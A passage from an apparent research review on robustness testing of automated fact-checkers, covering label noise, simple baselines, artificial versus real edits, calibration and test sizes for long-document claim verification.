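| Word statistics, claim only | 55.2 | 42.7 | 60.2 | 39.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, claim only | 64.0 | 47.0 | 53.9 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with search | 70.8 | 47.3 | 34.5 | 44.2 |
| SANCTUARY | 70.9 | 70.2 | 37.0 | 44.6 |
| AIC CTU | 60.6 | 56.6 | 39.7 | 45.2 |

On ClimateCheck, a simple program that counted the words in the claim, without using any evidence, beat both competition systems by more than 20 points. It had been trained on other ClimateCheck claims, so it could learn which wordings tend to go with each verdict. The ranking also depends on the measure. SANCTUARY got more AVeriTeC verdicts right than AIC CTU, but on the competition's own measure, which also requires sound evidence, SANCTUARY scored only 0.22 and AIC CTU scored 0.54.

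Usmanova and colleagues make five recommendations, all of which a robustness test should follow: include simple baselines, use several domains, test with gold evidence as well as search results, report results for each verdict separately, and measure the errors in the labels. To cover several domains, the test could use company reports, court judgments and novels, at least one of them unlike anything used to develop the checker.

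They also suggest treating differences below five points as possible label noise. In a sample of 40 apparent model errors, two annotators agreed that 38% were labelling mistakes or debatable cases. The annotators were language models, so the figure is rough. Huang and colleagues found similar problems when they reviewed disagreements between their checker and SciFact's labels, and the checker's estimated accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7%.

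Matched items reduce this problem but don't remove it. With two possible verdicts, a wrong label makes right answers count as wrong and wrong answers count as right, so it also reverses any change between the short and long versions. If a share *e* of the labels is wrong, a true loss of *d* is measured as (1 − 2*e*)*d*. With 5% wrong labels, a five-point loss would look like 4.5 points.

### What researchers have asked for

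Aarnes and Setty (2025) suggested that future work edit the evidence, edit parts of claims, and add multi-step reasoning and counterfactual cases. To address the gaps described in earlier sections, future work could also move the evidence, break cross-references and measure confidence.

| Proposal | Done so far | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the evidence | Aarnes and Setty (2026) used revised Wikipedia sentences | Matched edits in whole reports |
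| Edit part of a claim | *Fact2Fiction* planted evidence against separate parts | Changing one part and asking which part fails |
| Multi-step reasoning | *XL-DocBench* and Feng and colleagues ask questions that need several pages | Minimal pairs of claims that need several pages |
| Counterfactual cases | *Learning to Learn from Context* altered long public documents | The same claim against both versions |
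| Move the evidence | Bernardelle and colleagues, up to 16,384 tokens; Ebrahimzadeh and Salili, up to a million | Moving it for edited claims |
| Break cross-references | *CRAwLeR* tests whether a search finds linked passages | Verdicts when a link is wrong or missing |
| Measure confidence | Apparently little for long documents | Whether confidence falls along with accuracy |

The research agenda should start with tests that edit the evidence in whole reports, because they would connect research on wrong numbers with research on document length. Robustness tests should edit both claims and evidence, since models trained only on edited claims got worse when the evidence was edited instead.

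The test could also measure calibration with little extra work, by asking for a probability with every verdict and comparing the short and long versions. A checker is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. A checker whose accuracy falls from 90% to 80% on the long versions is much safer if its confidence falls too, because a person can then review the doubtful verdicts.

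Testing cross-references would require new labels as well as new edits. Suppose page 58 says that the fee figure excludes the items in note 14, and an editor changes the reference to note 41, which is about pensions. A careful reader might work out the mistake, or might reasonably decide that the document no longer settles the claim. Annotators would have to agree on the verdict before anyone could score a checker on it.

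### Are artificial edits too artificial?

Real errors may be harder to catch than planted ones, so a test made only of altered claims could well overstate how good a checker is. The checker that Han and colleagues chose for their system was right on 77.0% of original claims and 88.5% of deliberately altered ones, though the two sets may have had different mixes of verdicts, which could also explain the gap.

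Real errors can also differ in kind. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) found that detecting most of the errors in its test data requires world knowledge, and that models did best on errors that could be detected from the surrounding text. He and colleagues counted 187 errors in 50 real financial documents. Over half were simple, such as impossible dates, and 18% were reasoning errors, such as figures that contradict each other. The researchers deliberately raised the share of reasoning errors to 27% in their benchmark.

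These findings are good reasons not to treat a score on artificial edits as the error rate to expect in practice. They don't undermine the comparison between short and long versions, since both contain the same edit. The comparison requires artificial edits because nobody can find enough real errors that differ from the truth in exactly one figure.

The edits can still be more realistic. Huang and colleagues studied how models fail in real reports, then planted errors of the same kinds, such as citing the wrong source, reversing cause and effect, or dropping a qualification. Companies also reissue accounts with corrected figures, and the original and corrected versions would make natural pairs of long documents. A test could include a few dozen of these pairs and check whether the checkers rank in the same order on them as on the artificial edits.

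### Will stronger models make the test obsolete?

Some conditions in a robustness test will probably become too easy to be useful. The best models already retrieve single passages from up to a million tokens with few mistakes, so researchers may soon learn nothing from moving one clearly worded sentence around a report. Scores also go out of date quickly. Most of He and colleagues' results come from GPT-4o and small open models, and even the best *XL-DocBench* result, 44.0% for an agent using GPT-5.4, no longer measures the strongest systems. That result also comes from a question set from which the researchers had removed the easier questions.

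Progress on one part of the task doesn't guarantee progress on the others. GPT-5.4 Pro is newer and stronger than GPT-5, but it did no better on most of Aarnes and Setty's edits. If a new model gets both the short and the long versions right, we can conclude that length no longer matters for such claims. A high score on long documents alone wouldn't support that conclusion.

Better models require larger tests. A checker that makes no mistakes on 340 independent items could still have an error rate of up to 0.9%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, if errors are independent, it would give at least one wrong verdict in about 30% of summaries with 40 claims.
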